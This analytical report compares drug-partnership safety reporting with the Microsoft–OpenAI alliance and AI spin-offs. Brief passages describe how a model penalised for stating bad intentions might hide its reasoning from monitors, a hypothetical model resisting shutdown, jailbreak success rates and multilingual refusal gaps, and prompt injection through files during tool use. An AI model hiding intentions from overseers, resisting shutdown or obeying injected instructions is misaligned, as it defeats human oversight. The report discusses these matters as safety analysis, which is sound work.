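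Even under detailed rules, copies of a report do not stay the same. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (van Stekelenborg, Kara and colleagues, 2022) covers three years of urgent reports from seven drug companies. The companies sent regulators about 2.5 million versions of reports, each three times on average, for a total of 7.6 million transmissions. By the sixth version of a report, typically about 30% of recipients had missed at least one version. Some of them may still have had the latest facts, since a regulator that missed the third version may have received the sixth. But two organisations can easily have different accounts of the same patient, so companies that divide a database need to check which account is complete.

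### How Abbott and Takeda divided TAP

The American company Abbott and the Japanese company Takeda founded TAP Pharmaceutical Products in 1977 and ran it together for about 30 years. By 2007, it had revenue of $3.1 billion from two drugs, Prevacid for heartburn and Lupron for prostate cancer. In March 2008, Takeda announced that the two owners would divide TAP's value evenly (Takeda, 2008). They completed the deal on 1 May.

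| | Abbott | Takeda |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs on sale | Lupron | Prevacid |
| Drugs in development | None | All of TAP's |
| Staff | The commercial team for Lupron | All other commercial and support staff |
| Payments | Receives about $1.5 billion over five years | Pays it, based on future sales |

Prevacid sold more than Lupron, but its patent was due to expire in 2009, while Lupron's would last until 2015, according to Drug Store News' *Takeda, Abbott split TAP's assets* (2008). The payments to Abbott made up for the unequal split of the drugs. They also gave Abbott a continuing interest in Prevacid's sales, so both former partners stood to lose if a serious safety problem reduced those sales.

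Takeda's announcements do not mention the safety database or who would handle reports of harm. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require a manufacturer that receives such reports to submit them to the agency. Abbott therefore presumably became responsible for Lupron when it took over the drug, and Takeda for Prevacid and the drugs in development. Abbott would have needed all of TAP's reports on Lupron, which had been on the US market since 1985.

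The staff were probably harder to divide. TAP's safety reviewers may well have counted as support staff, in which case they went to Takeda. Abbott would then have received Lupron's records without the people who had spent years reading them. Abbott had its own safety staff, who could presumably continue the work, but they would have had to learn the drug's history from files.

TAP's split turned three organisations into two rather than creating a new competitor. TAP ceased to exist on 1 July 2008, when its remaining employees joined Takeda's existing US companies, according to Takeda. Takeda already had about $3 billion in US sales outside TAP, mostly from a diabetes drug, according to doc.surf. Abbott gained its first marketed cancer drug, so each owner became stronger in a field. An AI joint venture could end the same way if its owners already built their own models.

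### What happens to drugs that lose a partner

TAP's drugs were already successful, but many partnerships end while the drug is still in trials. Citeline reviewed nine years of licensing deals and found that half of the drugs that lost a partner stayed in development. Nearly two-thirds of those advanced by at least one stage of trials. Regulators eventually approved about 14% of all the drugs whose deals had ended.

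These figures do not measure the damage the endings did, because partners tend to drop unpromising drugs. Some of the approved drugs also reached the market in countries the ended deal had never covered, where losing the partner may have mattered little. The fall in inventions that Hohberger and colleagues found after early endings is better evidence of harm, because they compared similar alliances.

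Safety records matter after a split because half the drugs survive it. Suppose the departing partner ran a trial in which three patients developed liver damage at a high dose. Without those records, the remaining company may test the same dose and injure more patients. An AI developer that lost a partner's test results could often repeat the tests without hurting anyone, though it would have to pay for them again and might not know which ones to repeat.

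### How AI partnerships compare

AI partners usually have no equivalent of these arrangements, although some may have private agreements that outsiders have not seen.

| | Partners sharing a drug | Partners sharing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for safety reports | The licence holder in each country | Whichever company the contract names, if it names one |
| Who receives reports besides the partner | Regulators | Usually nobody |
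| What a report contains | Four required elements, in a standard format | Whatever each company chooses |
| How quickly partners must report | Within deadlines that they set to meet legal ones | Within any deadline in their contract |
| Who checks | The licence holder and regulators | Whoever has a contractual right to |
| Who must report after a split | Whoever holds the licence | Possibly nobody |

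Recent AI transparency laws have begun to require some reports to governments, but the drug rules have had far longer to develop. For a loosening alliance, the most useful feature of the drug rules is that a regulator receives reports while the partnership is still active. The regulator still has those records even if both companies lose theirs, and a former partner can look up a case without asking a rival for help.

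An AI version of the four-part report would be easy to write. It could identify the exact model version, the request or test, what the model did and who observed it. The version matters because developers change their models often, whereas a drug usually keeps the same active ingredient for decades. If the report left out the version, a former partner could not tell whether a fault affected its own copy.

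An AI developer's tests before release are more like clinical trials than patient reports. The drug rules cover both, and the deadlines in partners' agreements are more consistent for trials. However, a competitor can rarely learn how to make a drug from a safety report, and patents may protect the drug anyway. A report that a certain prompt makes an AI model explain how to grow a virus is itself dangerous, so AI partners have another reason to exchange short warnings rather than full details.

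Medicines for Europe's reason for ending the exchange of reports also applies less well to AI. If a cloud company keeps a copy of its partner's model and trains it further, the two versions will grow apart, as drugs from separate factories do, but a weakness in the original may remain in both for years. Microsoft still has its licence to OpenAI's technology, so a fault that either company finds in a shared model could matter to the other long after they become competitors. A contract could require them to exchange warnings as long as both use models with the same origin.

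Cost is a smaller obstacle for AI developers than for drug companies. Medicines for Europe complains that large makers of off-patent drugs have hundreds or even thousands of licensing relationships, each of which might need its own agreement. Six AI developers would need only 15 agreements to cover every pair. The number of reports could still be enormous, because millions of people use the same model and many would report the same fault. AI companies would need to remove duplicates, as drug companies do, but deciding whether two differently worded requests expose the same weakness is harder than deciding whether two reports describe the same patient.

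### Records without the people who understood them

The drug rules preserve data on harm much better than they preserve the judgement of experienced staff. A reviewer who has followed a drug for ten years might know that a group of liver cases came from one hospital, where patients were also taking another medicine. The database contains every case, but may not include her reasons for thinking the drug was not to blame. If the drug moves to another company and she does not, her successor may raise a false alarm, or miss a real problem that she would have recognised from a few odd details.

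European rules are meant to ensure that companies have capable staff. The consultation draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012) requires enough qualified people, continued training and a scientific evaluation of all information on risks. Under the draft, senior managers should also motivate employees through "shared values, trust and freedom to speak and act with responsibility". Every licence holder in the EU must also appoint a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. But a company can meet all these requirements with people who have never worked on the drug it has just taken over. Inspectors can also check a training record more easily than whether employees feel free to speak.

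Judgement matters even when the data are good. Van Stekelenborg and colleagues warn that reviewers at different organisations could make different clinical decisions about the same case. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, a study of the FDA's database, found that duplicate reports often differed on important details. Someone who knows the drug and its usual reporters is more likely to recognise that two such reports describe the same patient.

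Still, records can make lost judgement easier to rebuild. Abbott's reviewers could reread the original reports on Lupron and reach their own conclusions, which would have been impossible if TAP had kept only a summary. Similarly, AI partners could keep a model's full answers to a safety test as well as its score. A new tester could then mark the answers again and see where the old team had been too lenient. The partners could also record why they judged a worrying answer acceptable, since that reasoning is what a newcomer is least likely to work out alone.

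A handover period would preserve some of the testers' skill as well as the files. Testers from both companies could mark the same answers separately and discuss where they disagreed. They would have to do this before the partners became rivals.

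## The record of Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review powerful models before release. The board is probably the closest AI equivalent of a drug partnership's safety agreement, but Microsoft reportedly bypassed it in 2022. We know an unusual amount about this alliance, partly because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many internal documents public. Microsoft has begun training its own large models, so its safety practice may show what it learned from OpenAI.

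### What Microsoft had a right to learn

Microsoft invested in OpenAI partly because it had fallen behind Google. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far the company trailed Google in training models, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for another $1 billion, in return for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Because Microsoft had contributed 85% of the investors' money, it also had an effective veto over major decisions such as a merger or a new corporate structure.

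The licence covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this limit through later announcements. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would reportedly count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI on its own. In the theory of learning races, such a ban lowers a partner's private benefits.

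In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) broadly described its rights as access to OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, for use in its own products through 2030. The terms OpenAI (2025) announced that October were more precise and let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

| | Models and products | Confidential research methods | Building AGI without OpenAI |
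|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Licence through 2030, with a limit at AGI | Unclear | Not with OpenAI's research |
| From October 2025 | Licence through 2032, including models after AGI | Access until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Allowed, with a cap on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology before AGI |
| From April 2026 | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

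Under the October terms, OpenAI's research methods include models that it keeps for research or internal use. They do not include a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its architecture, or the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights, architecture and code along with its rights to the models.

Under this division, Microsoft may keep the code used to fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, even after it loses access to the underlying research. A model that OpenAI tested and decided not to release would presumably count as research, although it might reveal more about a new danger than any released model. It is unclear which category OpenAI's private safety tests belong to.

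It is also unclear whether Microsoft kept its rights to research methods after the amendment of April 2026. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to intellectual property "for models and products", and Microsoft published the same terms, but neither mentioned research methods. However, OpenAI and Microsoft's joint statement two months earlier (OpenAI, 2026) had also mentioned only models and products, while confirming that the October terms still applied. The omission in April is therefore weak evidence that the research rights ended, and Microsoft probably still has them.

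If so, the research rights should last through 2030 at most. They may no longer end earlier, because the April amendment made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress, and Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. But that wording concerns only payments, so a panel's verdict on AGI could still end the research rights.

### The Deployment Safety Board

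Microsoft described the joint board in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Teams from both companies documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The review also looked for abilities the developers had not yet discovered.

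Microsoft's description omits the thresholds, the names of the board's members and the procedure for settling disagreements. The membership does not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the members were safety specialists or executives with products to launch, or whether either company could block the other's release.

After the joint review, Microsoft reviewed the finished product by itself. For Bing Chat, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine that ran partly on GPT-4, Microsoft and OpenAI first red teamed the model together, which means they attacked it to find its faults. A team of experts then attacked the chatbot, and Microsoft also measured harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. To reduce the risks, Microsoft filtered content, released the chatbot gradually and limited the length of conversations.

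Both companies could learn from the process. Microsoft contributed its Responsible AI Standard, an internal set of rules, and OpenAI its experience of building and releasing models. If both kept the records, each should still be able to see how they assessed GPT-4. Reviewers who discussed borderline results together may also have learned something from each other's judgement.

But OpenAI's directors could not rely on being told accurately what the joint board had decided. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. The other two enhancements may have failed the review or never gone through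 it.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and the users did not know they were trying an unreleased model. Researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

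OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when somebody informally told director Tasha McCauley about it after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey had already reported that Altman failed to tell the directors, and Windows Central covered a similar Wall Street Journal account. These reports may share sources, so they are not necessarily independent confirmation.

The test drew attention again in 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called it one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. In a deposition for the case, McCauley reportedly said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety review before a launch in India. But that account refers to GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, so it may concern a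 different release.

Microsoft's account of its tests in India changed. In 2023, it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". Its spokesperson Frank Shaw also told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reported that Microsoft confirmed GPT-4 had been used in the tests after the New Yorker investigation appeared. The statement about 2020 may still be accurate, since GPT-4 did not exist then. Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users had apparently received disturbing replies months before the chatbot became notorious elsewhere, but it is unclear whether GPT-4 generated them.

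OpenAI's response at the trial was more general. Its lawyers got a witness named Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's company xAI. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI publishes a safety framework and the results of model tests, but that the company declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI. None of this explains what OpenAI did when it learned of the India test.

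Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4. That could be true despite the India test, because the board might have reviewed the model after the test but before the wider launch of Bing Chat in February 2023. Microsoft went ahead with that launch even though OpenAI had warned it about the risks of launching a chatbot that used the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

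The problem in India was a lack of authority rather than a lack of knowledge. Microsoft had helped design the review process and reportedly knew that OpenAI objected. But it had a copy of the model, computers to run it and a search engine with many users, so it could go ahead without the board's approval. A drug company that did the same would have to deal with a regulator as well as its partner.

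The companies were still working closely together in 2022, so loosening did not cause this failure. A looser alliance might make a repeat less likely if OpenAI withheld each model from Microsoft until the review was over. However, OpenAI's products still ship first on Microsoft's cloud under the April 2026 terms, so Microsoft presumably receives many models before the public does.

### Access without understanding

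Even a partner with extensive rights may learn little if the other side doesn't explain its work. In June 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had recently taken charge of Microsoft's AI division, was studying the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* that Microsoft had rights to the products OpenAI had launched but not to its early research. In practice, though, Microsoft often saw products long before launch. Some Microsoft engineers also needed detailed knowledge of OpenAI's algorithms to build the computers that trained OpenAI's models.

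That autumn, Suleyman wanted OpenAI to explain o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. On a video call with leaders of both companies, he was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had taught o1 to do this. The Information reported the dispute, citing a person on the call and two Microsoft employees who had heard about it from others.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was entitled to withhold the documentation. Albergotti's sources said Microsoft could not look at experimental research, but o1 was already a product. The October 2025 terms also said Microsoft's rights to research methods would "remain", which implies it already had some. Whatever the contract required, OpenAI could evidently delay or limit an explanation more easily than it could withhold a model that Microsoft was selling.

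This matters for safety because developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or misuse. How far they can trust that reasoning depends partly on how they trained the model. For example, a model penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to hide them. A partner that can read the reasoning but does not know about the penalty could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

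Microsoft may also have lacked the expertise to use what it received. In 2025, a source familiar with the partnership said that Microsoft constantly asked OpenAI to explain its technology and did not know what questions to ask, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech*. The source also said that OpenAI did not have to share products until they were finished, so it could share them "as late as possible". Microsoft could then announce a new product on the same day but would find it hard to build its own. Late access would also leave less time for safety tests, since a company that receives a model two weeks before launch can repeat its partner's tests but will struggle to design new ones.

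The claims about Microsoft's expertise deserve some caution because they come from an anonymous source and were made while the companies were negotiating OpenAI's restructuring, when OpenAI had an interest in making its help look indispensable. Still, they fit Hamel's theory of why some partners learn little. The o1 dispute suggests a lack of openness, and Microsoft's repeated questions suggest that it had trouble absorbing what it already had, problems that a longer licence would not solve.

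### Microsoft's safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, before the October terms that freed the company to pursue AGI alone. The current version of Microsoft's framework dates from February 2026.

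| | Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | The same, but undefined for the two new dangers | High and critical |
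| Reasons for initial tests | A team aims for frontier capabilities, or training uses more than 10²⁶ operations | New AI laws cover the model, or Microsoft fine-tunes a model heavily | OpenAI plans to release a frontier model, or a system's abilities rise sharply |
| When deeper tests recur | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risks | After significant changes in abilities or use |
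| Who decides on release | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |

Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model does unusually well, Microsoft tests it directly for dangerous abilities, using the tools and prompting methods that a skilled attacker might use. It then rates each danger. If a rating is high or critical, the model needs further safeguards to bring it down to medium or below, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating. Executives make the final decision based on written test results and a recommendation.

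Suppose a model helps someone with a science degree develop a known biological weapon. This is a high risk under both versions of the framework, so Microsoft could not release the model until it had reduced the danger, perhaps by teaching the model to refuse such requests. If the same model learned to resist being shut down, this would count as loss of control under the 2026 version, which does not specify how serious the problem must be to stop a release. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for this danger and how much risk to accept.

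Some of the 2026 changes made the rules stricter. Microsoft added a round of general tests after the later stages of training, and promised to publish important revisions to the framework within 30 days. Internal experts independent of the development team now decide whether to involve outside testers. Other changes gave Microsoft more freedom. It dropped the six-month deadline for repeating the deeper tests but kept it for the general ones. It now reviews the framework at least once a year rather than every six months.

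In the framework's change log, Microsoft attributes the update as a whole to new rules in the EU, California and New York, and the new schedule for deeper tests to emerging industry standards. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the main dangers in its own framework in April 2025, ten months before Microsoft added harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind was already tracking harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. So Microsoft does not appear to have inherited its additions from OpenAI.

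The 2026 framework covers only some of the OpenAI models that Microsoft adapts. It requires the initial tests when fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training, and most fine-tuning uses far less. Microsoft still reviews models below that threshold under its general AI rules, but it may depend on OpenAI's tests for the most serious dangers.

Microsoft's framework did not mention the joint Deployment Safety Board in 2025 and still does not, so the omission is weak evidence that the board has ended. The framework also deals mainly with Microsoft's own models, whereas the known joint reviews concerned OpenAI's. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking AI before release, which might have replaced the joint board or might operate alongside it.

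### How Microsoft tested its own model

In June 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it had trained from scratch. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, says the developers did not train the model on the output of other companies' models. Microsoft therefore now has at least some of the skill it reportedly lacked when it asked OpenAI about o1. The technical report does not show whether that skill came from OpenAI, new employees, published research or Microsoft's own experiments.

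Microsoft built safety into reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. An unsafe answer received the lowest possible reward, however well written it was. The developers found this rule necessary because ordinary quality scores often failed to catch unsafe answers. In one audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's policies still scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality. The developers also penalised the model for refusing harmless requests.

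They then tested how easily people could get the finished model to break the rules, and compared it with competitors' models.

| Test or danger | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests and needless refusals | A better balance than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories, including chemical and biological weapons |
| About 9,500 jailbreak prompts | Simple attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, combined techniques 17.6% and adaptive attacks 26.8% |
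| More than 2,170 scenarios for internal red teaming | The success of attacks in priority areas fell by about 22% during development |
| Requests in less widely used languages | The model answered some requests in Yoruba, Khmer and other languages that it refused in English, and further training narrowed the gap |
| Dangerous abilities, such as helping people build weapons | Outside the scope of testing for this release |
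| Attacks on the model while it uses tools | Outside the scope of internal red teaming |

The jailbreak results were similar to those for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Simple attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 7.0% of the time, combined techniques 13.9% and adaptive attacks 32.3%. The comparison isn't exact because the results for other companies' models included the effects of those companies' own filters.

Microsoft's tests of weapons requests mostly measured whether the model refused, rather than how much dangerous help it could give. A model that refuses almost every ordinary request for help with a virus could still give dangerous help to someone who jailbreaks it. More than a quarter of adaptive attacks succeeded, so the model's dangerous abilities matter. Microsoft excluded direct tests of those abilities from this release.

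The model's size may explain the exclusion. A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is six operations for every active parameter and every token, or piece of text. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 34.7 billion active parameters, and its initial training used about 33.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.6 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 7% of the 10²⁶ operations that automatically required initial tests under the 2025 framework. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which used thousands more chips. The 2026 framework bases the requirement on the scope of new laws instead. The model may therefore have fallen outside the framework, but the technical report's discussion of safety testing doesn't establish whether it did. The report also contains no rating from low to critical.

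Size is a weaker explanation for why the internal red teaming did not cover tool use. Microsoft trained the model to edit files and run software tests, and it solved 73.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test. A model that can act on a computer can follow malicious instructions hidden in a file, not just those in a user's request. Microsoft's product description, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), warns that the company has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted material without human oversight or other controls.

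Microsoft AI's June *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, a short document meant to tell customers about the model, contains much less. Six fields are marked as not supplied by the provider, including those for supported languages, acceptable use and a public summary of the training data. For safety, the card refers readers to the technical report. Microsoft was then offering the model only in a private preview.

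Microsoft later filled some of these gaps. Microsoft AI published the *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*, and the product description contains the warnings about unsuitable uses that the June card lacked. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), the wider public preview followed in August. The page also lists newer models, including MAI Cyber 1 Flash, so the June report should not be taken to represent all of Microsoft's current practices. A blank field showed only that Microsoft had not published the information, which it may have had all along.

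### What came from OpenAI?

Many of Microsoft's practices resemble OpenAI's, but other companies have them too. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus that safety frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The group's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes similar agreement on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

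Microsoft traces its framework to voluntary commitments that it and 15 other AI companies made in May 2024. By March 2025, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the Korean company Naver had also published frameworks, according to a list by METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models. These companies wrote about many of the same dangers without needing an alliance with OpenAI.

Microsoft also rates those dangers much as OpenAI's 2023 framework did. Both frameworks use low, medium, high and critical ratings, assess each model before and after adding safeguards, and allow release only if the final rating is medium or lower. Their definitions for biological weapons are also similar. In both, helping an expert make a known weapon is a medium risk, and helping an expert make a highly dangerous new weapon is a critical one.

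Microsoft probably drew on OpenAI's work here, but it didn't need private access because OpenAI's framework was public. Microsoft kept the four ratings in 2026, although OpenAI had reduced its own to high and critical in 2025. This is consistent with Microsoft borrowing an early version and then developing it separately, though Microsoft may simply have preferred the original.

| Microsoft's practice | Link to OpenAI | Most likely source |
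|---|---|---|
| Testing for weapons and cyber risks | OpenAI also tests for them | Common industry practice |
| Four risk ratings, with release only at low or medium | A close match with OpenAI's 2023 framework | OpenAI's public document, perhaps with help from joint work |
| Reviewing models that reach capability thresholds | The joint board did this from 2021 | Possibly the alliance |
| A specialist team that attacks AI systems | OpenAI also does red teaming | Microsoft, which set up its team in 2018 |
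| Training models to rank conflicting instructions | OpenAI researchers published work on this | Published research |

The practice Microsoft is most likely to have learned through the alliance is using capability thresholds to decide which models need a review before release. The companies were doing this together years before the voluntary commitments of 2024. But Microsoft brought its own rules for reviewing AI to the joint board, so the partners may have developed the practice together rather than Microsoft learning it from OpenAI.

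The technical report contains a clearer trace of OpenAI's technology, though not of its safety knowledge. MAI-Thinking-1 divides text into tokens using software that OpenAI released publicly. Microsoft had seen somewhat better results with versions it trained itself, but chose OpenAI's because it worked more easily with existing in-house tools. Years of using a partner's technology can thus shape a company's later choices even when it builds its own model.

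By contrast, Microsoft's report omits results from tests of dangerous biological and cyber abilities, which OpenAI usually includes in its public reports on new frontier models. Microsoft took part in joint reviews with OpenAI and has a framework that calls for such tests on sufficiently capable models, so it should know why they matter. It may have run them privately on MAI-Thinking-1 or be saving them for stronger models. A future Microsoft model that clearly falls within the framework would better show whether the company has kept the practice of publishing these results.

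## Staff moves and spin-offs: do people carry safety norms with them?

Microsoft learned about OpenAI's safety work as a partner, while Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Research on older industries gives some idea of how much a spin-off like Anthropic inherits from its parent company.

### What spin-offs inherit

*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied disk drive makers from 1977 to 1997. Former employees of existing makers founded 40 of the 153 firms that entered the industry in those years. These spin-offs averaged about 2.5 such founders each. All were senior, and nearly three-quarters came from research engineering or production.

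The researchers scored each firm's technical know-how by how much data its drives stored per square inch. If a firm's best drive stored 60 megabytes per square inch and the best rival drive of the same diameter stored 100, the firm scored 0.6. They also scored how often a firm was among the first to sell drives of a new diameter.

Spin-offs inherited both market and technical know-how. A third of those whose parents were market pioneers became pioneers themselves, compared with 7% of the rest, and only four of the 40 started with lower technical scores than their parents. But the technical inheritance was modest. If one parent scored 0.2 higher than another, its spin-off would be expected to score only 0.03 higher over its lifetime.

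Subsidiaries and joint ventures of existing disk drive makers had about the same technical advantage over ordinary start-ups as spin-offs did, but they were not clearly better at pioneering markets. An alliance may therefore pass on technical skill without the willingness to act on it, perhaps because the parent's managers still influence decisions.

Firms strong in only one kind of know-how produced more spin-offs than firms strong in both. Agarwal and Echambadi's team think engineers leave when their employer will not use their inventions. For example, Seagate and Miniscribe developed a 3.5-inch drive but decided not to sell it, and frustrated employees of the two firms founded Conner Peripherals.

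*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) looks more closely at working habits, following 513 Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. Of these, 137 had a founder who had recently worked at another firm in the area. The estimates imply that these spin-offs had a failure rate about 38% lower than comparable new firms in their first six years, with no clear difference after that.

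Firms founded by former name partners, the senior lawyers a firm is named after, resembled their parent firms more closely in their areas of law and their ratio of junior lawyers to partners. They also failed at less than half the rate of firms founded by former junior lawyers. But name partners who came from larger firms were at a disadvantage, possibly because they brought habits that suited a big organisation.

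Founders also carry bad habits. Spin-offs from firms that had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail. Phillips found that these spin-offs did not fail mostly when they were young, as they should have if the split had simply damaged both firms. Groups in the paper boat experiments almost never adopted a newcomer's worse routine, but founders can set the routine themselves.

Neither study measured norms directly. A law firm can copy its parent's staffing without copying how its lawyers respond to bad news.

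### What the parent loses

A law firm's risk of failure rose about fourfold when one of its lawyers left to start another firm, on top of the effect of ordinary departures at the same rank. The extra risk faded by about 10% a year, so the estimates imply that the firm's risk was still 2.5 times the normal level after five years and took about 14 years to return to normal.

The damage depended heavily on whether the two firms competed. The parent's risk rose about 1.5 times if the new firm worked in no more than a quarter of the parent's areas of law, and about seven times if it worked in more than half. Much of the harm may therefore have come from losing clients rather than skill.

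These figures are a poor guide to what happens at a whole AI company. A typical law firm in the study had only a few partners, whose clients could leave with them. OpenAI kept its models, computers and Microsoft's money when Anthropic's founders left, and it released ChatGPT less than two years later. A single safety team is closer in size to these firms, and could suffer as badly from losing a senior member.

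### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic have explained their split differently. When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said he shared its goal of responsible AI and that his group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. It did not mention a dispute over safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that he and his colleagues had their own view of how to develop AI safely, and that trying to change someone else's vision was less productive than pursuing his own with people he trusted.

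These accounts are compatible, since people can share a goal but distrust each other's way of reaching it. But OpenAI's forecast about products proved wrong. By August 2026, Anthropic's estimated annualised revenue was $47 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, describes Anthropic's founders as departing safety staff. The group could also build large models, because it included Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out how models improve as they grow.

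| Practice | At OpenAI before the split | At Anthropic | At OpenAI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models on people's ratings of their answers | Published in 2017 with DeepMind; Amodei was a co-author | Used for Claude | Kept, and used for ChatGPT |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally | Chris Olah led a team | Olah continued the work | Partly kept, then rebuilt |
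| Holding back a model for safety reasons | Released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 | Kept the first Claude for research in 2022 | Tested GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch |
| Training a model to follow written principles | No published method | Introduced in 2022 | Published a related method in 2024 |
| Linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities | No published policy | Introduced in September 2023 | Introduced in December 2023 |

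Interpretability is the clearest case of staff carrying a practice from OpenAI to Anthropic, because dated papers and named people connect the work at the two companies. At OpenAI, Olah's team had traced small groups of artificial neurons in models that recognise images. Within a year of the split, Anthropic was publishing similar work on language models.

OpenAI kept some of its skill in the field, but its new work took a different direction. Two of Olah's co-authors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, stayed and contributed to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model. By August 2024, five of their co-authors on that project had also left, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever.

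The norm of holding back a model is harder to trace. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had used its first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and had begun deploying Claude once the gap between it and public models narrowed. The founders may have brought this caution with them, but OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-4. Microsoft reportedly still tested GPT-4 in India before its public launch.

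The last two practices in the table appeared at Anthropic after the split, so its founders did not simply bring them from OpenAI. OpenAI then adopted something similar, possibly because of staff contacts, public documents or shared pressures. The spread of written frameworks is a separate matter, but it suggests that a parent can learn from its spin-off.

### Later moves

In 2024 OpenAI lost many of the people who worked on the dangers of future AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, estimated that their number had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

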